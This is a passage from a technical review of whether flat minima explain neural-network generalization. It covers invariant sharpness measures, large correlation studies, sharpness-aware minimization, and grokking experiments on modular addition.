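One repair is to multiply curvature by the size of the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) defines the measure for a layer as the squared length of its weights times the largest eigenvalue, or the trace, of the Hessian for that layer. In the example, this is w₁²w₂² = 1 for the first layer at every solution. Rescaling the layers of trained image classifiers by random factors between 5 and 25 did not change this measure, but the ordinary Hessian measures lost most of their correlation with the generalization error.

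Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, refined this into relative flatness, which they derived from a theory of generalization. Let w be the weight matrix of one layer and φ the vector of features that it receives from the layer below. For any matrix A,

(w + wA)φ = w(φ + Aφ)

Changing the weights by wA therefore has the same effect as changing the features by Aφ. If the weights are ten times larger, the same relative change in the features corresponds to a weight change ten times larger, so the curvature has to count a hundred times as much. Relative flatness is

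κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ × Tr(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of units s and t in the layer

Here wₛ holds the weights into unit s, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the dot product, and Hₛₜ is the Hessian block whose entries are second derivatives with respect to one weight into unit s and one into unit t. A low κ means the loss barely changes when the features change slightly.

Relative flatness predicts good generalization only under further assumptions. The training examples must represent the data well in feature space, the labels must be free of noise, and the correct label must stay the same in a neighborhood of each training example's features. In synthetic experiments, the correlation between relative flatness and the generalization gap disappeared when the labels were not locally constant. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of features m grows. For n examples it shrinks only as n^(−2/(4+m)), so with 100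 features, halving it would take 2⁵² times as much data. Petzka and colleagues regard this as a worst case and expect real data to behave much better.

Under the assumption that the correct label is constant around each stored example, a network can generalize by lookup, comparing new inputs with stored ones. Alice's digit-sum rule breaks this assumption in input space, because adding 1 to a digit flips the label. The assumption could still hold in feature space if the lower layers had computed the digit sum, but then those layers would contain the algorithm, and the measure applies only to the layer above them.

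For a linear model with squared error, relative flatness is a constant times the squared length of the weight vector. All perfect fits of such a model have the same curvature, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, so their relative flatness differs only if their weight vectors differ in length.

Adaptive sharpness scales the perturbation of each weight to the weight's size. If each weight in the example may move by 0.1, the worst loss is 0.022 around (1, 1) and 0.52 around (10, 0.1). If each may move by a tenth of its own size, the worst loss is 0.022 around both. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an optimizer that lowers the worst loss within a small radius of the current weights. Kwon and colleagues introduced an adaptive version in 2021. According to *FAM* (2023), SAM depends on the parameterization and the adaptive version does not, but the adaptive version lacks a theoretical link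 to generalization. Scaling perturbations to weight size also assumes that zero weights need no tolerance.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, replace the Hessian H with G⁻¹H, where the metric G is a matrix that defines the distance between nearby weight settings. The eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates, provided one transforms the metric too. In the example with v = 10w, a step of 1 in v is a step of only 0.1 in w, so the metric and the curvature in v are both 0.01. Their ratio is 1, as it was in w.

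Ignoring the metric can also distort description lengths. Kristiadi and colleagues computed a standard Bayesian score for a trained network, the natural logarithm of the probability of the data under the model, using a formula that contains the Hessian's determinant. The score was −212.7 in the ordinary coordinates and −227.1 with weight normalization, a difference of about 21 bits, although the network and its loss were identical.

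Their solution works for any metric, so invariance gives no reason to prefer one metric over another. The solution also doesn't help with rescaled copies, which are different points in the same space. They left that problem for future work.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids the problem because it does not depend on finite curvature. A smooth change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. In the example, the LLC is ½ at every solution. However, the LLC describes only the limit of small tolerances, and the sampler used to estimate it still runs in particular coordinates.

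| Measure | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling single units | Smooth change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Squared layer weights × curvature | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Relative flatness | Same | Same, after standardizing the features | Changes |
| Adaptive sharpness | Same | Same | Changes |
| Hessian with its metric | Changes | Changes | Same |
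| LLC | Same | Same | Same |

### SGD has its own coordinates

Defenders of flatness can reply that SGD takes steps in a particular set of coordinates, so it treats equivalent solutions differently. For example, at a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 20. On the curve w₁w₂ = 1, it can therefore settle only where w₁ is between about 0.22 and 4.5, which excludes (10, 0.1).

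The starting weights restrict the outcome further. When the steps are small, gradient descent on this loss keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, because the two squares change at the same rate. Training from (0.2, 0.1) therefore ends at about (1.008, 0.993), and training can end at (10, 0.1) only if w₁ starts near 10. The same is true of each ReLU unit, with the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights in place of w₁² and w₂². Training from ordinary small weights therefore tends to reach fairly balanced copies and is unlikely to reach the extreme copies that Dinh and colleagues describe.

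Copies that compute the same function also learn differently. In the example, the output moves toward its target at a rate proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is also the trace, so an error shrinks about 50 times faster near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1) if the steps are small enough. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses this effect by rescaling a ReLU network to a copy with better training dynamics. After further training, two copies can compute different functions.

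The reply shows that flatness can describe what SGD selects, but it doesn't show that the selection matters for test error. Label noise would push the weights from (4, 0.25) toward (1, 1) and lower the trace from 16.06 to 2 without changing the function. With weight normalization, such changes happen in ordinary training. The loss doesn't depend on the length of v, so its gradient is perpendicular to v, and every step of plain gradient descent makes v longer. Curvature with respect to v falls in proportion to 1/|v|², so a minimum can become flatter by this measure while the function stays the same.

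Kristiadi and colleagues note that plain gradient descent implies the ordinary Euclidean metric, whereas Adam implies one built from recent squared gradients. When sharpness was measured in each optimizer's own metric, Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's. A claim that training finds flat minima therefore needs to specify the metric, and a comparison between optimizers also needs a reason for choosing that metric.

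### What can still be proved

Since rescaling can sharpen any solution but flatten it only so far, one can compare solutions by their flattest copies. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, studied which copies these are. He calls one point flatter than another if the loss changes less within every sufficiently small distance of it. This also separates points with equal Hessian eigenvalues, as in the loss

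x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴

The largest eigenvalue is 2 at every solution with x₂ = 0, but the fourth-order term makes the loss rise more steeply away from x₁ = 0, so only the origin is flat.

Josz applied the definition to networks that multiply two weight matrices X and Y to reproduce a given matrix M. A solution is flat exactly when the spectral norms of X and Y, the largest factors by which they can stretch a vector, both equal the square root of M's spectral norm. In the two-weight example, the flat solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). All solutions compute the same function, so flatness has no bearing on generalization here.

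The connection between flatness and generalization returns when the solutions compute different functions. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) studied two-layer networks with homogeneous activations, such as ReLU and squaring. The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and the labels depend on only a few input directions. They compared solutions with zero training loss by the lowest Hessian trace each could reach through rescaling.

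For ReLU this lowest trace has a simple form. Scale each unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, and let a be its outgoing weight. The curvature along the outgoing weight is about ½, because the unit is active on half of the inputs, and the curvatures along the incoming weights add up to about a²d/2. Rescaling by α turns the total into

α²/2 + a²d/(2α²)

which is smallest at α² = |a|√d, where it equals |a|√d. Over the whole network, the lowest trace is about √d times the sum of the |a|. Weight decay leads to the same ranking, since the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling can reach is twice the sum of the |a|. In this setting, the flattest solutions are also the ones with the smallest weights, so the theorem cannot favor flatness over small weights as an explanation.

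Vardhan and colleagues studied solutions that fit the training labels with irrelevant features because their incoming weights are nearly at right angles to the directions that matter. They proved that, for ReLU, even the flattest copies of these solutions have a trace on the order of √n times the lowest possible one (√n is about 22 for 500 examples). They also proved that all solutions close enough to the lowest trace generalize, with a test loss that shrinks as the data grow.

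The second result requires a network that can represent the true rule almost exactly, and labels with almost no noise. With 500 examples and 1,000 hidden units, the noise would have to be below roughly 0.0014 for labels of size 1. Both results concern only the flattest solutions, and a solution that is flat but not among the flattest may still generalize badly. Other researchers have constructed counterexamples, with inputs made of zeros and ones or of ones and minus ones, where some of the flattest solutions generalize badly.

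The experiments used 500 examples in 100 dimensions and networks with 5,000 hidden units. Vardhan and colleagues drew the incoming weights at random with a chosen alignment to the true directions, then calculated the flattest outgoing weights that fit the data. When the labels depended on five directions, the flattest solutions generalized for all three activations tested. When the labels depended on one direction, the flattest ReLU solutions did not generalize, probably because the units were too similar to one another for the theorem to apply. None of these networks was trained by gradient descent, and nobody has proved that SGD or SAM reaches the flattest solutions, except in special models.

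## Tests of whether flatter networks generalize better

Theorems about the flattest solutions don't establish how sharpness relates to test error in the networks people train in practice. To study this, researchers have trained large collections of networks, measured the sharpness of each, and checked whether the flatter ones did better on test data.

### Thousands of image classifiers

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 quantities that might predict the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. They varied batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimizer, depth, width, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. With three values of each setting, there were 2,187 combinations, and they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each one. They stopped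 each run at a cross-entropy of about 0.01, so that the networks fitted their training data about equally well. Repeated runs and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks.

They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of networks in which the one with the higher measure also had the larger gap, minus the share in which it didn't. A score of 0.5 means that the measure ranks three pairs in four correctly.

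The best sharpness measure was based on how far a network's weights could be moved in the worst direction, with each change scaled to the size of the weight, before training error exceeded 10 percent. It scored 0.48 across all the networks, compared with 0.40 for a version without this scaling. The length of the weight vector scored 0.07, and the number of weights scored −0.18, because larger networks generalized better.

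Jiang and colleagues also compared networks that differed in a single setting. The last column of the table gives the score of a rule of thumb based only on that setting, such as "a higher learning rate generalizes better".

| Setting varied | Sharpness, unscaled | Sharpness, scaled to weights | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
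| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

For the first three settings, sharpness ranked the networks about as well as a rule that ignores the weights. Sharpness may therefore predict generalization only because it reflects the learning rate. With dropout, the networks that generalized better tended to be sharper by the unscaled measure.

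A high overall score can also mislead, because a measure that captured only a network's depth and otherwise guessed would have scored 0.36. Jiang and colleagues checked how much information each measure still provided about which of two networks has the larger gap after they accounted for any two of the settings. Scaled sharpness provided at least 5 percent of the information needed, about as much as the true gap would provide with random noise of 5 percentage points added.

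Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging over settings because it can hide systematic failures. They took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, trained ten networks with each, and counted how often a measure picked the better setting. Over 1.6 million comparisons, each of 24 measures ranked at least one pair of settings wrongly every time. One flatness measure derived from PAC-Bayes bounds did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely when depth rose from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

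This is a strict standard, since a measure that is right for 95 percent of the pairs still fails it. But if flatness caused generalization, we would need to explain why it predicts the wrong direction so consistently in particular cases.

### Transformers and unfamiliar data

Both studies used fairly small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used transformers and larger datasets. They measured adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not change, so Dinh and colleagues' objection does not apply. In the main image experiments, they measured the largest rise in loss on groups of 256 training examples when each weight could change by up to 0.2 percent of its own size.

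| Networks | What varied | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Weight decay, image alterations, dropout | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, most fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, weight decay and others | None useful on ImageNet, negative on unusual images such as sketches |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
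| 200 ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, image alterations | Strongly positive within groups, weak or negative overall |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Same as above | No strong positive relation, even within groups |

In the ResNet18 experiment, the same data can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that two networks trained on unaltered images have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 8 and 9 percent, and that two trained on altered images have sharpness 3 and 4 and errors of 4 and 5 percent. The flatter network has the lower error within each group, but the sharper one does in all four pairs that mix the groups, so the overall rank correlation between sharpness and test error is −0.33. For the real ResNets, the overall correlation was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another.

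The learning rate explains part of the reversal on unusual images. A large learning rate gave flatter networks both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning. When training from scratch, it often improves generalization too. When fine-tuning CLIP, however, it damages the features the model learned from a much bigger dataset. Those features help with sketches, so the flatter networks did worse.

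The BERT comparison has the fewest confounders, because the networks differed only in their random seeds. They all did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, so there was little difference to predict. On one set of unusual sentences, their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 percent, but sharpness was still almost useless for predicting them.

The right definition of sharpness depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear model whose coefficients are each a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. The solution (3, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than (1, 1, 1, 1) by the average-case measure (3 against 4) but sharper by the worst-case measure (3 against 1). Average-case sharpness is the better guide to generalization if few inputs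 matter, and worst-case sharpness is better if they all do.

### Training for flatness

The early correlations encouraged researchers to make flatness part of the training objective, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had done. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed SAM, which minimizes

max L(w + ε) over all ε of length at most ρ, plus a penalty on the squared weights

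"Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization" motivates its method with an upper bound on test loss. The bound is the highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with the squared length of the weight vector divided by ρ².

Finding the true maximum at every step would be too slow, so SAM uses two gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch and move the weights to w + ρ × g/|g|, which is uphill.
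2. Compute the gradient there, on the same batch, and use it to update the original weights w.

The valley with loss ½(1 + b²)a² shows why SAM favors flat regions. At a = 0.01 and b = 3, the slope along b is ba² = 0.0003, so ordinary gradient descent hardly moves b. With ρ = 0.05, SAM's uphill step takes a to about 0.06, where the slope along b is 0.0108. SAM therefore pulls b toward the flat part of the valley 36 times as strongly as ordinary gradient descent does.

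SAM takes twice as much computation per step, so Foret and colleagues allowed the ordinary runs on CIFAR twice as many epochs and reported the better result. In their longest runs, with the strongest image alterations, SAM lowered the test error of a wide ResNet from 2.2 to 1.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1 to 12.8 percent on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it lowered the best error of a 152-layer ResNet from 20.3 to 18.4 percent. The largest gains came with noisy labels. When 40 percent of CIFAR-10's training labels were random, SAM raised test accuracy from 68.8 to 93.4 percent.

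SAM also lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of one CIFAR-10 run from about 24 to 1. The drop is a doubtful explanation for the gains. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2022 report by Kaur and colleagues that this eigenvalue does not always predict generalization, even among networks trained by standard methods.

One of Foret and colleagues' results also fits the theory poorly. Their bound concerns a single perturbation that raises the loss on the entire training set. In practice, SAM computes a separate perturbation for each batch or part of a batch, and smaller parts gave better test accuracy. The description-length argument is about the full training loss, so it does not explain why smaller parts help.

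### When the flattest network is a lookup table

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) looked for cases where flatter networks do not generalize better. Each input in their task is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They studied two-layer ReLU networks that fit the training data exactly, measured sharpness by the Hessian's trace, and trained with SAM on 100 examples with d = 30.

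They proved that if every hidden unit has a bias, a constant added to its input, then a network that uses pure lookup can be among the flattest. The reason is easy to check by hand. For half the squared error, the trace at a perfect fit is the average squared length of the output's gradient. An active unit with activation h and outgoing weight a adds

h² + a²(d + 1) ≥ 2|a|h√(d + 1)

The products ah of the active units add up to the label, which is 1 or −1, so the trace of any perfect fit is at least 2√(d + 1), or about 11.1 for d = 30. A lookup network reaches this minimum by giving each training example a unit that is active only on that example, with a and h in the right proportion. It is right on the 100 training examples and wrong on all the other inputs, of which there are about a billion. Another network with the same trace computes the correct rule, so flatness does not distinguish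 them. In the experiments, SAM did not find a solution that generalized.

Without biases, each unit is active on one input of almost every opposite pair, so no unit can respond to just one example. All the flattest networks then generalize, given a number of examples of slightly higher order than d. Results were even better with a simplified form of batch normalization, which rescales each unit by its typical activation. SAM found a network whose four strongest units responded almost only to the first two input numbers, each to a different combination of signs, so seeking flatness did produce a reusable algorithm here.

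The hardest case for the theory is a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the whole hidden layer to a fixed length for each input. Some of the flattest networks again memorize their training data, but SAM found one that generalizes. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to that network, and Wen and colleagues did not establish what. One candidate is a bias toward low-rank features, which use only a few independent directions. Wen and colleagues mention that related work has discussed such a bias in SAM.

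### Better networks at sharper minima

SAM can even produce sharper networks by some measures. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without common regularizers. For each of ten random seeds, all methods used the same starting weights and data order. The table shows averages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It uses the relative flatness measure of Petzka and colleagues, on which a higher value means a sharper network.

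| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 |
| Altered images | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Altered images and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The networks with the best test accuracy were by far the sharpest. But confidence confounds this comparison, because with cross-entropy, curvature falls as a network becomes more confident in its answers. Jiang and colleagues had avoided this problem by stopping every run at about the same loss. The networks trained on unaltered images fitted every image, so they may be flat largely because they are confident. This could account for much of the gap between the top four rows and the bottom two.

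Sharper networks did not always do better either. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made ResNet18 sharper and slightly less accurate. Mason-Williams and colleagues also report that, on language data, the benefits of regularization can come with greater sharpness.

A smaller experiment separates sharpness from memorization more cleanly. Networks learned to tell points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, and the researchers moved the circles closer together in steps. All the networks classified the test points perfectly, but the minima were sharper when the circles were closer. A narrower gap requires a more precisely placed boundary, and so presumably more precise weights. This agrees with the description-length argument, in which harder tasks can need longer descriptions. Comparing the sharpness of networks trained on different tasks therefore reveals little about which one has overfitted.

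### More data, smaller volumes

The amount of training data matters in a similar way. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* describes networks trained on between 0.1 and 100 percent of a dataset. The researchers used 500 random directions to estimate the volume of the region around each solution where the loss on a chosen set of examples stays below 0.1.

A network trained on 60 MNIST digits and a network trained on all 60,000 both fit the 60 digits. On the loss surface of those 60 digits, the first network had a much larger volume, but it scored 67 percent on test images, compared with about 98 percent for the second. Training on the 60 digits alone never produced the better network.

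This is a counterexample to the claim that the flattest solution generalizes best, but it is only weak evidence against the coding argument. The better network was found using 59,940 additional examples. A learner with only 60 digits cannot distinguish that network's small region from the many small regions that generalize badly, so the large region can still be the better choice.

When the researchers measured each network on its own training data, the volume shrank steadily as the data grew. For their basic MNIST network, the largest distance the weights could move scaled as the number of examples to the power −0.18. Ten times as much data cuts this distance by a third, which adds 0.6 bits per weight to the description. The tolerance on the loss stayed fixed, so the extra bits reflect what the network needs to fit more digits. A convolutional network, which generalized better, needed only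 0.3 more bits per weight for the same increase in data. As with other volume estimates, the absolute numbers are unreliable. The pattern did not hold for two simpler tasks, a two-dimensional spiral and modular arithmetic.

Adding wrongly labeled examples shrank the volume more than adding the same number of correct ones. When the data stayed the same and only the optimizer changed, smaller batches and SAM both led to larger volumes and better test accuracy, so the flatter networks were better. Sharper networks were better when the amount of correct data varied. Randomly altered images act somewhat like extra data, which may be another reason Mason-Williams and colleagues' best networks were sharp.

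Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that one of the PAC-Bayes measures from Jiang and colleagues' study had nearly the same value for a 50-layer ResNet on MNIST, a similar set of clothing images and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were very different. A bound based on the probability that random weights fit all the training labels ranked the three datasets correctly. This probability reflects the total volume of solutions, so it is closer to a description length than the flatness of any single minimum is. But their approximation of it leaves out the optimizer and any features the network learns, so the bound cannot explain why one training method generalizes better than another.

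### What a correlation across training settings can support

If raising the learning rate makes networks both flatter and more accurate, flatness and accuracy will be correlated even if flatness has no effect on accuracy. Such a correlation can still help predict which networks will do better among those trained in similar ways. For example, someone choosing between learning rates for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with everything else fixed, could expect the flatter network to do better. But the correlation gives no reason to expect the same from a fine-tuned CLIP model, where the relation between learning rate and accuracy changes. In either case, testing the networks on a small held-out set would usually be a more direct way to find out which is more accurate.

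Zhang and Louis propose testing a measure by changing a training setting that barely affects test error and checking whether the measure stays about the same. They tested the path norm, which adds up the products of squared weights along every path from input to output and does not change when layers are rescaled. Jiang and colleagues had given it an overall score of 0.37. When Zhang and Louis switched from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm on small training sets fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while test error hardly changed. A measure can therefore correlate with generalization across one collection of networks and still mostly reflect the choice of optimizer.

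Showing that flatness causes generalization requires changing sharpness while leaving everything else alone. Rescaling the layers does this, and test error does not change. For sharpness measures that rescaling does not affect, any change in sharpness also changes the learned function, and nobody knows how to change only the part that matters for flatness. SAM comes closest, but Wen and colleagues' layer-normalization case shows that SAM can generalize for reasons other than flatness. The experiments best support the narrower claim that some training choices, such as smaller batches and SAM, make certain image classifiers both flatter and more accurate. They do not show whether those classifiers rely on lookup or on a reusable algorithm.

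## Lookup or algorithm in small networks

A classifier can label a new photograph correctly by comparing it with similar photographs it has stored, so we can't tell from its test accuracy whether it uses lookup or an algorithm. Modular addition is a cleaner test. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 113, 100 and 50 give 37. Raising either number by 1 always changes the answer, so copying the answer from a similar stored pair isn't reliable.

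Small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, quickly fit the pairs they train on but get most other pairs wrong. If training continues with weight decay, their accuracy on unseen pairs later jumps to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalization, called grokking, in 2021.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out what such a network computes after the jump. It represents each number as an angle on a circle with p marks. Adding two numbers adds their angles, and going once around the circle subtracts p automatically. The network's score for a candidate answer c contains terms of the form

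cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for several whole numbers k. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone and p = 113, the wrong answer next to it would score 0.998, so the network needs several values of k to tell them apart. The same weights serve every pair, so this is a reusable algorithm.

A single run therefore produces two solutions with the same architecture, the same training data and nearly the same training loss, but only one is an algorithm. If flatness distinguishes the two, it should change at the jump, and if flatness is the cause, pushing a network toward flat regions should trigger the jump.

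### Flatness at the jump

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on half of all pairs for a million steps to look for a change at the jump. They used Petzka and colleagues' measure of relative flatness, in which a lower value means a flatter network. It stayed high while the network was memorizing and dropped sharply near the start of generalization. Neural collapse, the tendency of a network's last features to form one tight cluster for each label, had already begun during memorization.

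Han and colleagues note that this timing does not show that flatness causes generalization. They therefore trained networks with a reward for sharpness, but on photographs and movie reviews instead of modular arithmetic. An image classifier trained with the reward throughout reached about 60 percent accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78 percent without it. On 100 classes from ImageNet, the figures were 38 and 43 percent. When they removed the reward halfway through the CIFAR-10 run, accuracy rose quickly and the relative flatness measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They concluded that relative flatness is "a potentially necessary and more fundamental property for generalization".

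"Necessary" is a strong word for these results, because the sharp CIFAR-10 network still classified 60 percent of unseen images correctly, when guessing would give 10 percent. The reward for sharpness also interferes with ordinary learning, because it is largest when the network is uncertain, while the cross-entropy loss pushes the network to be certain. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues had to cap the size of the last layer's weights and fix the length of the features. A network trained this way may learn worse features for reasons unrelated to flatness. Han and colleagues also report that rewarding flatness does not improve generalization much.

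### Flat networks that never generalize

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) ran the opposite experiment, pushing networks toward flat regions while training them on modular addition. The networks were transformers with one or two layers, trained with p = 97 or p = 113 on 30 percent of the pairs, or about 1,400 and 1,900 pairs. Runs used SAM, weight decay, both or neither. Harwani tried nine values of the SAM radius and repeated every setting with five random seeds. A run counted as generalizing if its accuracy passed 99 percent on both training and unseen pairs.

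None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, although they produced the flattest networks. With weight decay, 99 percent of the 200 runs generalized, whether or not they also used SAM. The table gives average results for the one-layer networks with p = 97.

| Training | Runs that generalized | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Largest eigenvalue | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 26% | 0.0017 | 27 |
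| SAM, radius 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34% | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 15 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.73 | 741 |

All runs used the full training set at every step, so there was no gradient noise. The jump therefore doesn't require the noise that is supposed to push SGD toward flat minima.

The networks that failed had learned part of the structure, so they were not pure lookup tables either, but they had not learned enough to meet Harwani's threshold. Across all settings, those trained without weight decay got between 26 and 45 percent of unseen pairs right on average, while guessing would get about 1 percent.

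Adding SAM to weight decay made the jump come up to four times earlier. In the one-layer networks with p = 97, the average fell from about 11,200 epochs to 2,800. SAM computes two gradients per step, so it reduced total computation by at most about a factor of two. In the two-layer networks, the jump came at most about twice as early, so SAM did not reduce total computation.

It is unclear whether flatness produced the speedup. Most of the one-layer networks trained with both methods ended up sharper than those trained with weight decay alone, as in the table. The two-layer networks showed the reverse, but their sharpness varied enormously between runs.

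### The dispute over the measure

Harwani objects that Han and colleagues' measure depends on how confident a network is. If a classifier with two labels scores the correct label 5 higher than the other, doubling the last layer's weights raises this lead to 10. Every answer stays the same, but the measure falls by a factor of 37, because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss shrinks faster than the squared weights grow. Han and colleagues also show in their appendix that scaling up the last layer lowers the measure.

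The objection applies equally to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which Harwani prefers. Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing, which lets the network become ever more confident in its training answers. This may explain much of the gap in sharpness between the networks with and without weight decay. Comparing them at equal training loss, as Jiang and colleagues did with image classifiers, would show how much of the gap remains.

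Harwani's results are still a problem for flatness under either measure. The networks trained with SAM alone were flat by both and did not generalize, so flatness isn't sufficient. This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, whose theory also requires the training examples to represent the data well. The networks that did generalize are evidence that flatness isn't necessary either. Among one-layer networks trained with both SAM and weight decay, the average relative flatness measure ranged from 17 to 14,300 depending on the setting, while no one-layer setting that failed to generalize averaged above 48. If generalization required a low value, the settings that generalized should have had the lower averages.

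### Weight decay and circuit efficiency

If flatness doesn't produce the jump, weight decay must cause it in some other way. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that two circuits compete inside the network, one that memorizes and one that computes the sum. A circuit is a set of weights that carries out one computation. Raising the score for the correct answer always lowers the cross-entropy loss a little further, but it usually takes larger weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights. The balance favors the more efficient circuit, which gives the same scores with a shorter weight vector.

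For grokking to occur, then, one circuit must generalize while the other does not, the generalizing circuit must be more efficient, and the network must learn it more slowly. The network first fits the data with the memorizing circuit. As the generalizing circuit develops, training can lower the loss further by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues confirmed in a simple simulation that these three conditions are enough.

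The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorizing circuit has to store every additional pair, so its weights must grow with the training set, while the generalizing circuit already handles new pairs. The researchers tested this by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. These networks needed longer weight vectors to give the correct answer the same score when the training set was larger, while the weight vectors of networks that used the circle method didn't grow. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and a few memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

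There should therefore be a critical number of training pairs below which memorizing is more efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had learned the algorithm would lose it if training continued on too few pairs. They trained networks on all pairs until their accuracy was perfect, then on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs dropped sharply to near zero, which they called ungrokking. The threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Close to the critical size, some networks settled at intermediate accuracy, such as 83 percent.

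These successful predictions make circuit efficiency the best-supported explanation of grokking when training uses weight decay. They also fit a description-length explanation, because the critical size resembles the point at which Alice's rule becomes shorter than her list. The experiments do not show whether the length of the weight vector or the number of bits in the description determines which circuit the network ends up using.

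The theory does not explain grokking without weight decay, which other researchers have observed, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favor the efficient circuit, but they did not test this. Harwani also notes that networks trained with a different optimizer, WanD, have learned modular arithmetic with much longer weight vectors than networks trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) need. There may therefore be no fixed weight length at which networks generalize.

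### A lookup network and a rule network with equal trace

Harwani also built two small networks by hand to separate flatness from weight size. The networks use Wen and colleagues' task, in which the label is the product of the first two of d inputs, each 1 or −1. Both have one hidden layer of ReLU units and fit the training data exactly.

The lookup network has one unit for each of the n training examples. The unit for example x has incoming weights r × x, a bias of −r(d − 1), and an outgoing weight equal to the label divided by r. When the network is given x, this unit's total input is rd − r(d − 1) = r, so the unit contributes the label. Any other example differs from x in at least one place, which lowers the unit's total input to −r or less, so the unit outputs zero. The network therefore outputs zero on every example outside its training set.

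The rule network has one unit for each combination of signs in the first C numbers. With C = 2, it has four units, which respond to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and ignore the other numbers. Each unit responds to about a quarter of the examples, and the network gives the correct output for every input.

In both networks, exactly one unit is active on each example, and the gradient of the output on that example has squared length r² + (d + 1)/r². The Hessian's trace is the average of these squared lengths, so both networks have the same trace, in line with Wen and colleagues' result.

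The two networks do differ in the size of their weights. With d = 20, n = 1,000, C = 2 and r = 1, the squared weights sum to 382,000 for the lookup network and 16 for the rule network, so weight decay would strongly favor the rule. This advantage depends on how many irrelevant numbers the rule network uses. With C = 12, it still gives the right answer on every input, but it has 4,096 units and its squared weights sum to about 549,000.

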